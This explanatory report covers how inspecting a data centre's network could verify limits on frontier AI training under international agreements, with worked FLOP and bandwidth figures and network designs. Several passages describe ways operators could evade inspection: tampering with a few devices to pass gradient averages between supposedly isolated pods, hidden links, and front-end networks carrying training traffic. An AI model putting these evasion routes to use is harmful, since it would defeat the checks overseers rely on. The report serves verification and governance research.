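# What a data centre's network reveals about its capacity to train frontier AI models

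## What can a data centre's network show an inspector?

Developers train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. Those chips can work on a single model only if a network moves data between them fast enough. The network consists of cables, switches, the cards that connect servers to it, and settings that determine which machines may exchange data. An inspector who could examine it would learn something about how large a model the owner could train there. This matters to anyone designing an international agreement on AI, because a limit on training does little good unless someone can check who complies.

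### Chips, training and FLOP

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A server, or node, holds several accelerators. A pod is a larger group of accelerators that engineers connect with fast links and treat as one unit. Pods range from a few dozen accelerators to several thousand, so the term is useful only when the number is given.

The same accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, they process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many steps. In inference, they run the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. A company with many users can run hundreds of copies of a model side by side, and the copies don't need to exchange data. But during training, all the accelerators are improving one set of weights, so they must keep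 combining their updates.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 can reach about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, and analysts often use that speed to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure dates quickly; *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites growth in training compute of more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

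Accelerators never reach their full rated speed in practice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that training commonly achieves about half of it. A first estimate of what a site can do is then a single multiplication: number of accelerators, times rated speed, times the fraction achieved, times the length of the run. For 16,000 H100s working for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

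16,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The multiplication assumes that all 16,000 can work on the same model. Whether they can is a question about the network.

### Three levels of network

The fastest links form the scale-up network, which joins accelerators within a server, a rack or a pod. Nvidia's version, NVLink, is proprietary. Baker and colleagues put speeds at this level in terabytes per second. The scale-out network consists of the switches and cables that join servers or pods across a site. Baker and colleagues put its speeds on the order of 100 GB/s, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inter-site links are fibre connections between data centres. Some sources give speeds in bytes (GB/s) and others in bits (Gbit/s). A byte is eight bits, so 100 GB/s is the same rate as 800 Gbit/s.

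A site's topology is the pattern of all these connections, meaning which devices are linked to which and at what speed. Sites differ mostly in their scale-out networks, because the scale-up links come with the servers or racks, whereas the operator builds the scale-out network on site from standard parts and can rearrange it later.

### Why a chip count is not enough

Two sites could each have 16,000 H100 accelerators but connect them differently. One might join them all in a single fast network, while the other divides them into 125 groups of 128 with no connection between groups. The two sites' purchase records would match, and their electricity bills and satellite photographs would be roughly the same.

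The joined site can complete the run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A group of 128 accelerators in the divided site can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, and would need about 31 years to match the larger run. The divided site performs as many operations in total as the joined one, but divides them among 125 separate small models. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a developer might evade a size limit by combining several small models into one system. The two sites are nearly equal at serving users, provided that a copy of the model fits into 128 accelerators.

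The wiring is worth inspecting because it can show whether a site is partitioned, which a chip count cannot. A partition divides the site into groups of chips that cannot communicate with each other, or can do so only slowly. This seems to prevent large-scale training but leave inference unaffected.

The example is small by current standards. O'Gara and colleagues already described frontier developers as typically using more than 100,000 H100s. But it illustrates the kind of number an inspector would want, which is a capacity bound, the largest training run in FLOP that a site could complete in a stated time with its present or declared network. The time must be stated because one group of 128, given three decades, would exceed thresholds that look safely out of its reach over three months.

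### Could, could not, and could not in this hall

Evidence about a network might support a claim that a site could perform a training run of a given size, that the site could not, or only that one part of the site could not. These claims require very different amounts of proof.

To show that a site could perform a training run, an inspector has to find enough accelerators and a network fast enough to join them. The inspector might still overestimate the site's capacity if switches are faulty or electricity is short, but the estimate is based on equipment that exists. In verification generally, according to Harack and colleagues, showing that an object or process exists is usually straightforward compared with showing that none does.

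A finding that the site could not perform the run is much harder to support, because it depends on four conditions. The inspector must have found every link, including any the operator would prefer to hide, and the hardware for covert links keeps getting smaller. The cables and settings must stay as they were on the day of the visit. No other site may take part in the run. Finally, there must be no training method that works over the slow connections that remain. Inspecting the site cannot settle this last condition, because it depends on the state of research, some of which is secret.

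Harack and colleagues offer partial remedies for the difficulty of proving a negative. Inspectors can start by testing the specific claims in the operator's declarations, while a separate effort looks for anything the declarations leave out. Computing power is also finite, so every accelerator that inspectors can account for in a declared, permitted activity is one fewer for a hidden run. This limits the size of any hidden activity but does not prove that there is none. The limit is only as reliable as the count of chips, and they note that secret chip production would undermine it.

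A claim about one part of a site is more modest and perhaps more useful. An operator might say that the accelerators in one hall, wired as isolated pods of 128, only serve users, and that any training takes place next door. Baker and colleagues see a use for this arrangement where a rule covers AI development but not deployment. If some chips are in groups that are impractical for training, inspectors can set them aside and focus on the rest. But the rest may be large. If the operator isolated 12,000 of the 16,000 accelerators, the other 4,000 could still complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

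Inspection then depends on the boundary between groups of accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack on it. In a large training run, each group can train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, as long as the groups regularly average their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. An operator who tampered with only a few devices could use them to pass these averages secretly between supposedly separate groups. This takes much less effort than tampering with every chip.

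### Capacity is not use

All of these claims concern what a site could do, not what it has been used for. A site with one excellent network may have been used all year to answer users' questions or simulate the weather, and its cables would look the same as if it had been used to train models. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it, and Harack and colleagues make the same point about knowing a site's scale and hardware. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, and think site inspections could probably detect the training runs only if the chips kept activity logs.

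Evidence of how a data centre has been used has to come from records of activity. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that log a sample of the data passing between servers, sensors that measure power draw, and interviews with staff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and storing a timestamped digital fingerprint of it. The operator must later be able to match its declared work to that fingerprint. Recording traffic is easily confused with inspecting the wiring because both involve the network, but the wiring shows only what traffic could pass through the cables, not what did.

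Capacity evidence still has two advantages. First, it is available before a training run begins, while a check on finished work may come only after the forbidden model exists. Second, Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data centre would perceive "building layout, hardware inventory, and hardware connections" but hardly anything secret, which should make such visits easier to accept than access to code or data. They add that inspecting one AI data centre in detail might be a substantial task, and that frequently inspecting the world's millions of AI chips is not feasible.

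### Who has proposed it

No known international agreement in force gives inspectors the right to examine an AI data centre's network. The proposals concern possible future treaties, and in June 2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still described the political will for them as something that might arise later. The precedents come from arms control. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 tightly structured inspections a year to count particular pieces of hardware.

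The same authors list a "networking limit" among the rules that a data centre might break. Their list of tasks for inspectors includes checking chip identifiers, total computing speed, security measures and signs of tampering, but not cables or switches. In 2024, the idea of a networking limit was more developed than the idea of how to check one.

O'Gara and colleagues devote a section to this subject, which they call "verifiable cluster configuration". Their first reason for wanting it is to check developers' reports of how much computation went into a model. Such a report is complete only if it covers every device that took part, and knowing how devices are connected helps to expose omissions. For cases where the risk justifies restrictions, they describe two designs. In the "fixed set", an idea from earlier work by Kulp and colleagues, the manufacturer or operator assembles chips into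 a pod. The chips exchange data at high speed only with others in the pod, and they disable themselves if they detect an unauthorised change. In the "adjustable cap", each chip carries a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it connects to, and refuses connections beyond a set number, which a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower.

Both designs need a component that has information about the whole topology. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them, and a server's processor has similarly local information. The operator's management software has the full picture, but the operator controls it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send, so that whoever issues the keys decides how many chips can work together. They leave open whether this can be made secure. A fixed set would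 be hard to maintain even for honest operators, because parts of a large cluster fail regularly and have to be replaced.

Harack and colleagues consider a version that needs no special chips. Each pod of a few dozen GPUs would connect to everything outside it through a single, deliberately slow network link, and inspectors or sensors would confirm that the link stayed slow. This verified cap on the data rate between pods, called an interconnect limit, requires almost no sensitive information, but an operator could easily undo it, so the monitoring would have to be thorough. The cap might have to be as low as 1 Mbit/s to hold up against likely advances in training methods, and the operator would then need another way to load models into the pods. Harack and colleagues see such measures as a way to make large training runs slower and more expensive, and doubt that the measures could amount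 to a true ban.

Baker and colleagues put less weight on the wiring. They mainly want to verify how chips are used, and they count chips controlled by a single owner as one large cluster, even when the chips are spread over many locations. Harack and colleagues go further, making the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with very little loss of efficiency. O'Gara and colleagues, by contrast, say that fast interconnection is essential for frontier training "based on current training techniques", and treat scattered training as a challenge that may grow. How much an inspector can conclude from a slow link between two pods depends on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

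## Why does training a frontier model need fast links between chips?

The link speed needed for training depends on what data the accelerators have to send each other and how often. Both depend on the calculations in a single training step, which a developer repeats hundreds of thousands of times in a large run.

### One training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of weights, called matrices. A training step starts with a batch of text passages, which may contain many millions of tokens. In the forward pass, each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and every layer turns that list into a new one for the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a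 single number, the loss, measures how far the predictions were from the actual text.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. These results form the gradient, which has one number per weight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. A training step therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

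When several copies of the model each process part of the batch, they produce different gradients. The all-reduce adds these together and returns the total to every copy. The optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes) then updates all the copies identically. The next forward pass uses the new weights, so in standard training it cannot start until the exchange is complete. If one copy's gradients arrive late, every accelerator in the run sits idle.

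### Four ways to divide the work

Developers have to split a frontier model across many accelerators because no single one can hold it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the training, describes one configuration in which 16,384 H100s processed about 16.8 million tokens per training step. Each step required about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each H100 achieved 400 trillion FLOP/s, so a step lasted about 6.2 seconds.

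Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four basic ways to divide this work, and give a formula for the traffic each one creates. In the table, N is the number of weights, b the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers, d the length of a token's activation list, f the larger width inside a layer, and n the number of parts the developer divides the work into.

| Method | What the developer divides | What the accelerators send | How often | Numbers sent per step, in total |
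|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | 2N(n − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | Each weight matrix | Partial results | In every layer, forward and backward | About 8bL√(dfn) for large n |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | Activations and their gradients | Whenever a token crosses from one part to the next | 2bd(n − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | Blocks of weights within a layer | Activations and their gradients | In every layer that has such blocks | 2bd(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

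The formula for data parallelism is the only one without b. So with that method, a larger batch adds arithmetic to the step without adding gradient traffic, whereas in the other three methods the traffic grows with the arithmetic.

For data parallelism, Meta's configuration had 128 complete copies of the model, each spread over 128 accelerators and working on its own share of the batch. The copies exchange large volumes of gradients, but accelerators can send the gradients they have finished while they calculate the rest. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system Meta built for the later Llama 4 models, reports that this traffic usually adds little delay because it overlaps with computation. Developers therefore send it over the scale-out network, across the longest distances in the site. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism,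 saves memory by dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the accelerators, which must then collect the weights they need from one another.

Tensor parallelism is far more demanding. Each accelerator in a group calculates part of a layer's result, and the group must combine the parts before it can continue. This usually takes two all-reduces per layer in each of the forward and backward passes. Each accelerator receives about 240 GB per step, according to a rough calculation from Llama's dimensions. That would take nearly five seconds over one of Meta's 400 Gbit/s scale-out links, and Si and colleagues note that often none of this traffic overlaps with computation. Meta therefore split each matrix among only the eight accelerators of one server, which exchange data over NVLink. *TACO* (2026), a paper on compressing these exchanges, describes them as the main traffic inside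 servers and as sensitive to both link speed and delay.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group a set of layers, called a stage. A group sends activations to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients of the same size from it in the backward pass. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the size of one transfer as passages × tokens per passage × activation length × bytes per number. For one Llama passage of 8,192 tokens, that is 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 268 MB. Each copy processed 16 passages per step, so a boundary between stages carried roughly 0.7 GB/s in each direction, which a scale-out link can easily handle.

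The drawback is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first passage reaches it. With s stages and m passages, the simplest schedule leaves accelerators idle for a fraction (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m) of the time. With 16 stages and 16 passages, they are idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced this idle time by giving each group several non-adjacent sets of layers, so that each passage went through the groups more than once. This multiplies the number of transfers, but they are small enough that the schedule still saves time overall.

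Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A routing component selects a few experts for each token. The developer puts the experts on different accelerators, so activations have to travel to the selected experts and back. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes this as an all-to-all exchange, in which any accelerator in the group may send data to any other. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that, with experts spread over only a few groups, this exchange moves no more data than simple tensor parallelism.

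Even so, this traffic can exceed the capacity of a scale-out link. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 384 selectable experts per layer and uses six for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that each GB/s of link speed lets the expert traffic keep up with about 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computation. By that ratio, an accelerator with the H100's rated speed would need about 160 GB/s, three times the capacity of a 400 Gbit/s link. Keeping the exchange within a server avoids the problem. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the American company Arcee AI did this for its Trinity Large model by using expert groups of eight accelerators.

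### The gradient traffic of Llama 3.1 405B

An inspector who wants to know whether separate pods could train one model together needs a figure for the traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work one out for pods of 128 H100s, each holding a complete copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The formula is:

data rate = (number of weights × bytes per gradient number) / seconds per step

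The 405 billion gradient numbers, at 16 bits each, take up an estimated 812 GB. A pod sends and receives that amount every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s in each direction.

This is about 8 Gbit/s for each of the 128 accelerators when averaged over the whole step, or about 82 Gbit/s if only a tenth of the step is free for the exchange. Both figures are well below the 400 Gbit/s of Meta's links, so a site with considerably slower scale-out links could still run this step at close to full speed. But if a pod's only link to the outside were an ordinary 1 Gbit/s office connection, each exchange would take about 1.8 hours, and training would run about a thousand times more slowly.

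The estimate makes several simplifications, which do not all bias it in the same direction. Meta combined its gradients at 32 bits, which doubles their size compared with 16 bits. Scher and Thiergart also assume that a central server adds up the gradients, so each pod sends and receives them only once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that in a standard all-reduce, without such a server, each participant receives about twice the size of the gradient. Switches that add the gradients themselves can roughly halve this. The 6.2 seconds is a calculated average that excludes interruptions.

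For an inspector, the most important assumption is that the pods use only data parallelism between them. Scher and Thiergart say that a thorough limit would have to consider the other methods too. Suppose sixteen pods shared each copy of the model, each holding a sixteenth of the layers. With Llama's dimensions and the same total batch, each pod would exchange roughly 30 GB/s in each direction, counting both activations and gradients. That is less than a quarter of the published 131 GB/s, so the published figure is not the minimum these pods would need to train the model.

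The size of the model drops out of the formula if every weight takes part in processing every token. A model with twice as many weights has twice as much gradient to send, but on the same accelerators each step also lasts twice as long. What remains is:

data rate per copy = (bytes per gradient number × FLOP/s of the copy's accelerators) / (6 × tokens per copy per step)

Faster chips therefore raise the required data rate, and more text per copy of the model lowers it. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 accelerators and kept the total batch the same, each copy had half as much text to process per step. Utilisation, the share of rated speed that the accelerators achieved, fell from 43% to 41%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop to the smaller batch per copy.

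### What newer models change

Many of the largest models since Llama 3.1 405B, a documented case from 2024, have been mixtures of experts. Training these models produces gradients for all their weights, but each token is processed by only some of them, called the active weights. For the same amount of computation, gradient traffic is therefore higher than in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, by a factor equal to the ratio of total to active weights.

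Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, almost as many as Llama, but only 13 billion are active for each token. Sirovatka and colleagues trained it on 2,048 Nvidia B300 accelerators, with the model divided among groups of 128. Because the model has about 31 times as many weights as it uses for each token, gradient traffic would have been very heavy at Llama's batch size. But they used batches of about 100 million tokens, later raised to 134 million to improve throughput. If each accelerator had sustained the same 400 trillion FLOP/s as Meta's, a step at the larger batch size would have taken about 13 seconds. With 16-bit gradients, each group would then have exchanged about 63 GB/s in each direction, half the Llama figure. The B300 is newer and faster, so the actual rate was probably higher.

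DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek exchanges the experts' gradients at 16 bits, which halves the traffic compared with 32 bits. At that precision, the whole gradient is about 3.2 TB, four times that of Llama. But a step takes only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a Llama step, even at the largest batch size *DeepSeek-V4* reports, 94.4 million tokens. Each copy of the model must therefore exchange nearly six times as much gradient data per FLOP. If DeepSeek had used Llama's batch size, the figure would have been more than thirty times.

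### Latency and the limit on useful batch size

Developers cannot go on enlarging the batch indefinitely to relieve the network. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the direction in which to change the weights, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Beyond a certain point it is already precise enough, and additional text in the same step is mostly wasted. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

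improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half of the maximum possible improvement. Doubling the batch size raises this to two-thirds, so each step uses twice the computation to make a third more progress.

The limit matters because training steps must run one after another. A larger model needs more training text, so to meet a fixed deadline, the developer must either process more tokens in each step or complete the steps faster. Once the batch reaches its useful limit, the developer can only make the steps faster. The developer can add accelerators to do this, but each then has less to calculate between exchanges of data.

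Eventually the obstacle becomes latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives, which adding cables does not reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about one microsecond for a single message over InfiniBand, a common scale-out technology, and about ten microseconds for an all-reduce among eight accelerators in a server. They also measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100. In the training runs of the time, a multiplication took one to ten milliseconds, so these delays made little difference, but they would matter in a much larger run that had to finish in the same three months.

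They estimated that, with 2024 hardware, data movement would begin to reduce utilisation in three-month training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, but at about 10³¹ FLOP latency would make a three-month run impossible with any number of accelerators. They usually assumed a batch of 4 million tokens, but the limits grow with the square of the batch size, and they stressed that larger batches could permit much larger runs.

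Research on the critical batch size has since favoured the more optimistic assumptions. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that it rises steadily with training text, and quotes an earlier fit of 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For the 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that formula gives about 52 million tokens per batch, thirteen times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. This is a long extrapolation, since the fit comes from a model with 302 million weights.

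The choice of optimizer matters too. DeepSeek and Arcee both used Muon for most of their models' weights instead of AdamW, the older standard. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with Muon at twice the batch size of an AdamW run. The loss was lower than with AdamW and had no sudden spikes.

Trinity Large's batch of 134 million tokens is about 34 times the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. In their formula, that alone would raise the limits more than a thousandfold. The formula also divides by the model's sparsity, and using the ratio of total to active weights as a reasonable approximation reduces the increase to roughly 35 times. However, Arcee chose the batch size for throughput, and some of the text in each step may have contributed less to training than it would have in a smaller batch.

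Latency has not improved in the same way, because larger clusters need longer cables and more switches. Si and colleagues report that on Meta's network of more than 100,000 accelerators, messages take 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Training slows substantially if tensor-parallel traffic crosses between buildings, and with Nvidia's standard communication software the delays affected even data-parallel traffic. Meta wrote its own software, partly to reduce the number of control messages and copying steps in each transfer, and shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

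## How are the networks of large training sites built?

Most large training sites connect their servers through layers of switches. A switch is a box with many identical ports. It reads the destination of each incoming packet of data and sends the packet out through a suitable port. The size and speed of the network depend mainly on how many ports the switches have, how many layers there are, and how many cables run between the layers.

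### From one accelerator to another

Meta built an H100 cluster for Llama 3.1 405B. Each server has eight accelerators and eight 400 Gbit/s network cards for traffic to accelerators in other servers, according to *Meta's H100 clusters*, a set of technical notes on the hardware.

Suppose one accelerator sends gradients to another at the far end of the building. The data first crosses a short connection inside the server to a network card, which divides it into packets. The card sends the packets to a leaf switch, which in Meta's design sits in the same rack and serves the rack's two servers. The leaf switch forwards them to a spine switch, which connects many racks. The spine switch sends them to the leaf switch in the destination rack, which passes them to a network card that writes the data directly into the receiving accelerator's memory.

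Two accelerators under the same leaf switch can communicate without going through the spine. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs, and reports measurements from one of them. A two-byte message took 5.09 microseconds through a single leaf switch and 6.54 microseconds through a spine switch. Larger messages travelled at about 770 Gbit/s on either route, or 96% of the network card's rated speed.

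In their documents, operators may call a leaf switch a top-of-rack or tier-0 switch, and a spine switch a cluster or tier-1 switch. Some networks have a third layer above the spine, usually called the core or aggregation layer.

A large training site has rows of server racks, along with some racks that hold only switches. Most of the longer cables are glass fibre, with a plug-in transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. Thick bundles of fibre, called trunks, run to patch panels, where technicians can connect fibres by hand. Breakout cables split one port into several slower links. @Scale's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026), an account of Meta's design software, mentions thousands of possible rack positions and millions of fibre strands in a data centre. Nobody could work out the topology of such a site just by walking through it.

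Each server in Meta's H100 cluster has two further 400 Gbit/s cards, which connect it to a separate front-end network. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a similar network at Google that gives access to storage and general-purpose computers.

An inspector who examined only the scale-out network could miss that the front-end network may also be able to carry training traffic. Two front-end cards for eight accelerators provide 100 Gbit/s per accelerator, while the gradient traffic of Llama 3.1 405B averages only about 8 Gbit/s per accelerator. The switches behind the front-end cards may not be able to carry that full rate from every server at once. But Siman-Tov and Singh report that Google already uses its front-end network to connect sites for very large training runs.

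### Fat trees and their arithmetic

The usual arrangement of switches is the fat tree, also known as a Clos network. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for AI clusters. In its full form it is non-blocking, which means that every endpoint can send at full speed at the same time, whichever endpoints they are sending to. (An endpoint is one connection from a network card, and there is usually one for each accelerator.)

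To achieve this, each leaf switch has as many links going up to the spine as it has going down to servers. A leaf switch with k ports therefore serves k/2 endpoints. A spine switch uses all k of its ports to reach k different leaf switches. With two layers, the largest possible network has:

k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints

For a third layer, the designer groups k/2 leaf switches with k/2 spine switches to form a pod of (k/2)² endpoints. The spine switches now use half their ports to reach a top layer, whose switches can each connect k pods:

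k × (k/2)² = k³/4 endpoints

| Ports per switch | Example | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | A 51.2 Tbit/s switch with 800 Gbit/s ports | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | A 102.4 Tbit/s switch with 800 Gbit/s ports | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 512 | A 51.2 Tbit/s switch with 100 Gbit/s ports | 131,072 | 33.5 million |

Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, present the 128-port switch as Meta's new model, which has twice the capacity of the previous generation and sits in a liquid-cooled rack. Doubling the number of ports makes a three-layer network eight times as large, so an inspector needs to know the switch model as well as the number of layers.

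A full three-layer network of 64-port switches contains 5,120 switches and 196,608 links. Its bisection bandwidth, the smallest total data rate between two halves of the network, is half the number of endpoints times the speed of each. At 800 Gbit/s per endpoint, that is about 26 Pbit/s.

The formulas give the largest network that a type of switch allows, but many real networks are smaller. Their builders often use fewer spine switches and run several parallel cables from each leaf switch to each spine switch. If they leave some spine ports empty instead, the operator can later add leaf switches and servers without replacing existing equipment.

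Some designs don't use a tree. *UB-Mesh* (2025), for instance, proposes a mesh in which each device connects directly to every other device in its group, with the same pattern repeated at several levels. The formulas above don't apply to such a network.

### Oversubscription

A non-blocking network needs many switches and transceivers, and operators often economise on the upper layers. If a 64-port switch has 56 links going down and 8 of the same speed going up, the devices below it can send seven times as much data as the links above it can carry. This 7:1 ratio is called the switch's oversubscription.

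According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each rack in Meta's Llama 3 cluster held 16 accelerators, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 with full bandwidth between them. Eight pods in one building made up the cluster of about 24,000 accelerators. The top layer of the network, which connected the pods, was oversubscribed 7:1 (written as 1:7 in the paper). If every accelerator sent data out of its pod at once, each would get about 57 Gbit/s instead of 400. The bisection bandwidth of the whole cluster was about 0.7 petabits per second, compared with 4.9 for a non-blocking network of that size.

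Meta still trained a frontier model on this network. The run used 16,384 accelerators, more than five pods hold, so its traffic must have crossed the oversubscribed layer. Meta's software placed the work to keep traffic between pods low. Gradient traffic suits such a layer because copies of the model in the same pod can add up their gradients before exchanging anything with other pods. Each copy used 128 accelerators, so a pod has room for 24 copies, and adding up their gradients first reduces this traffic between pods by a factor of up to 24.

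Meta's newer networks are non-blocking over a larger area. Meta (2025) describes clusters of 18,000 accelerators that fill whole buildings without oversubscription. The company joins buildings with another layer of switches. Meta (2026) reports that oversubscription between a building's network and this layer is typically about 4.5:1, and 4.98:1 in one of its designs.

The ratio means little without the link speed. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports that Meta gives each of its Nvidia GB200 accelerators 800 Gbit/s of network capacity. At 4.5:1, each would still have about 178 Gbit/s for traffic leaving the building, three times what each accelerator in the Llama 3 cluster had between pods in the same building. But the newer accelerators are also faster, so they produce gradients at a higher rate.

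### Rails and planes

Two common variations on the fat tree could mislead an inspector, because they divide the switches into groups without dividing the accelerators.

One design is the rail-optimised network. In an ordinary layout, all the accelerators in an eight-accelerator server connect to the same leaf switch. In a rail-optimised layout, the accelerators in each server are numbered 1 to 8. The number 1 accelerators of many servers share one leaf switch, the number 2 accelerators share another, and so on. Each of these eight sets is called a rail. Developers usually give accelerators in the same position matching parts of the model, so much of their traffic passes through only one switch. If accelerator 1 has data for accelerator 5 in another server, it can first pass the data over NVLink to accelerator 5 in its own server, which then sends it along rail 5.

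*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a three-layer rail-optimised network at ByteDance that connects more than 10,000 accelerators. It also lists a "rail-only" design, in which each rail has a separate network of switches. Data can then change rails only inside a server, but all the accelerators can still work on one model.

The other variation is the multiplane network, which has become common as clusters have grown too large for three layers of 64-port switches. Araujo and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 accelerators, each with an 800 Gbit/s network card. Three layers of 64-port switches can connect only 65,536 of them. The designer could add a fourth layer, accept oversubscription, or build separate rails. Araujo and colleagues instead split each card's connection into eight links of 100 Gbit/s and connect each link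 to a different switch. The same switches then have 512 slower ports, enough for 131,072 endpoints in two layers. The site has eight such networks, called planes, and each accelerator connects to all of them.

For the same bandwidth per accelerator, this design uses three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network and two-thirds as many optical components. But it uses far more links, about 2.1 million in a full network if each 100 Gbit/s link is counted separately. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports "millions of links" in the company's training networks, which is consistent with this figure. The network cards must also spread every transfer evenly over all the planes, or one congested plane will hold up the rest. OpenAI and its partners developed a protocol called MRC to do this, and they have networks with four planes as well as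 eight.

Nvidia combines rails and planes in Spectrum-X, its standard design for scale-out networks. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with four planes of 200 Gbit/s each, which connect only at the servers' network cards. Sealed units without electronics, called shuffle boxes, sit between the cards and the leaf switches. They sort incoming fibres into the right order for each plane, which reduces cabling. Larger versions have a third layer of switches, which joins the rails.

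Every accelerator can reach every other one through each of the planes, but no cables link the switches in one plane to those in another. A diagram of the switches alone would therefore show four or eight unconnected networks. To find a real partition, an inspector has to trace paths between accelerators, including the links inside servers.

A network can also lack some cables without being partitioned. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10% of the links between leaf and spine switches in a test with 60 servers, the data rate of the slowest connections fell by 11%, from about 378 to 335 Gbit/s. With conventional Ethernet, a similar loss of links can reduce performance by a larger share than it reduces capacity, but Nvidia's switches and network cards steer traffic around the gaps. The physical tests involved only about a thousand accelerators, and the results for larger clusters, up to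 256,000 endpoints, come from simulation. Nvidia reports that customers have installed Spectrum-X in clusters that together contain more than a million accelerators.

### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch uses tiny movable mirrors to direct the light from one fibre into another. Unlike an ordinary switch, which handles each packet separately, it doesn't read packets. The connection stays in place until software moves the mirrors. Moving them has the same effect as unplugging a cable and plugging it in elsewhere.

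Google builds its TPU pods this way. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips made up of racks of 64, each wired as a cube with four chips along each edge. Each chip has direct links to its neighbours. The links on the cube's six faces go to optical switches, which can join cubes into a larger block whose opposite sides also connect. This topology, a three-dimensional torus, needs no packet switches. Each face has 16 of these links, so a cube has 96 and a full pod of 64 cubes has 6,144. They go to 48 optical switches, with 128 fibres to each.

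The mirrors move within milliseconds, so Google can give each job a block of the size and shape it needs and leave out a cube that has failed. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) reports that the company still uses this approach with its latest training chip, the TPU 8t. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) compares optical switches with patch panels, which also allow an operator to divide one cluster into several. The panels are cheaper, but someone has to move the fibres by hand.

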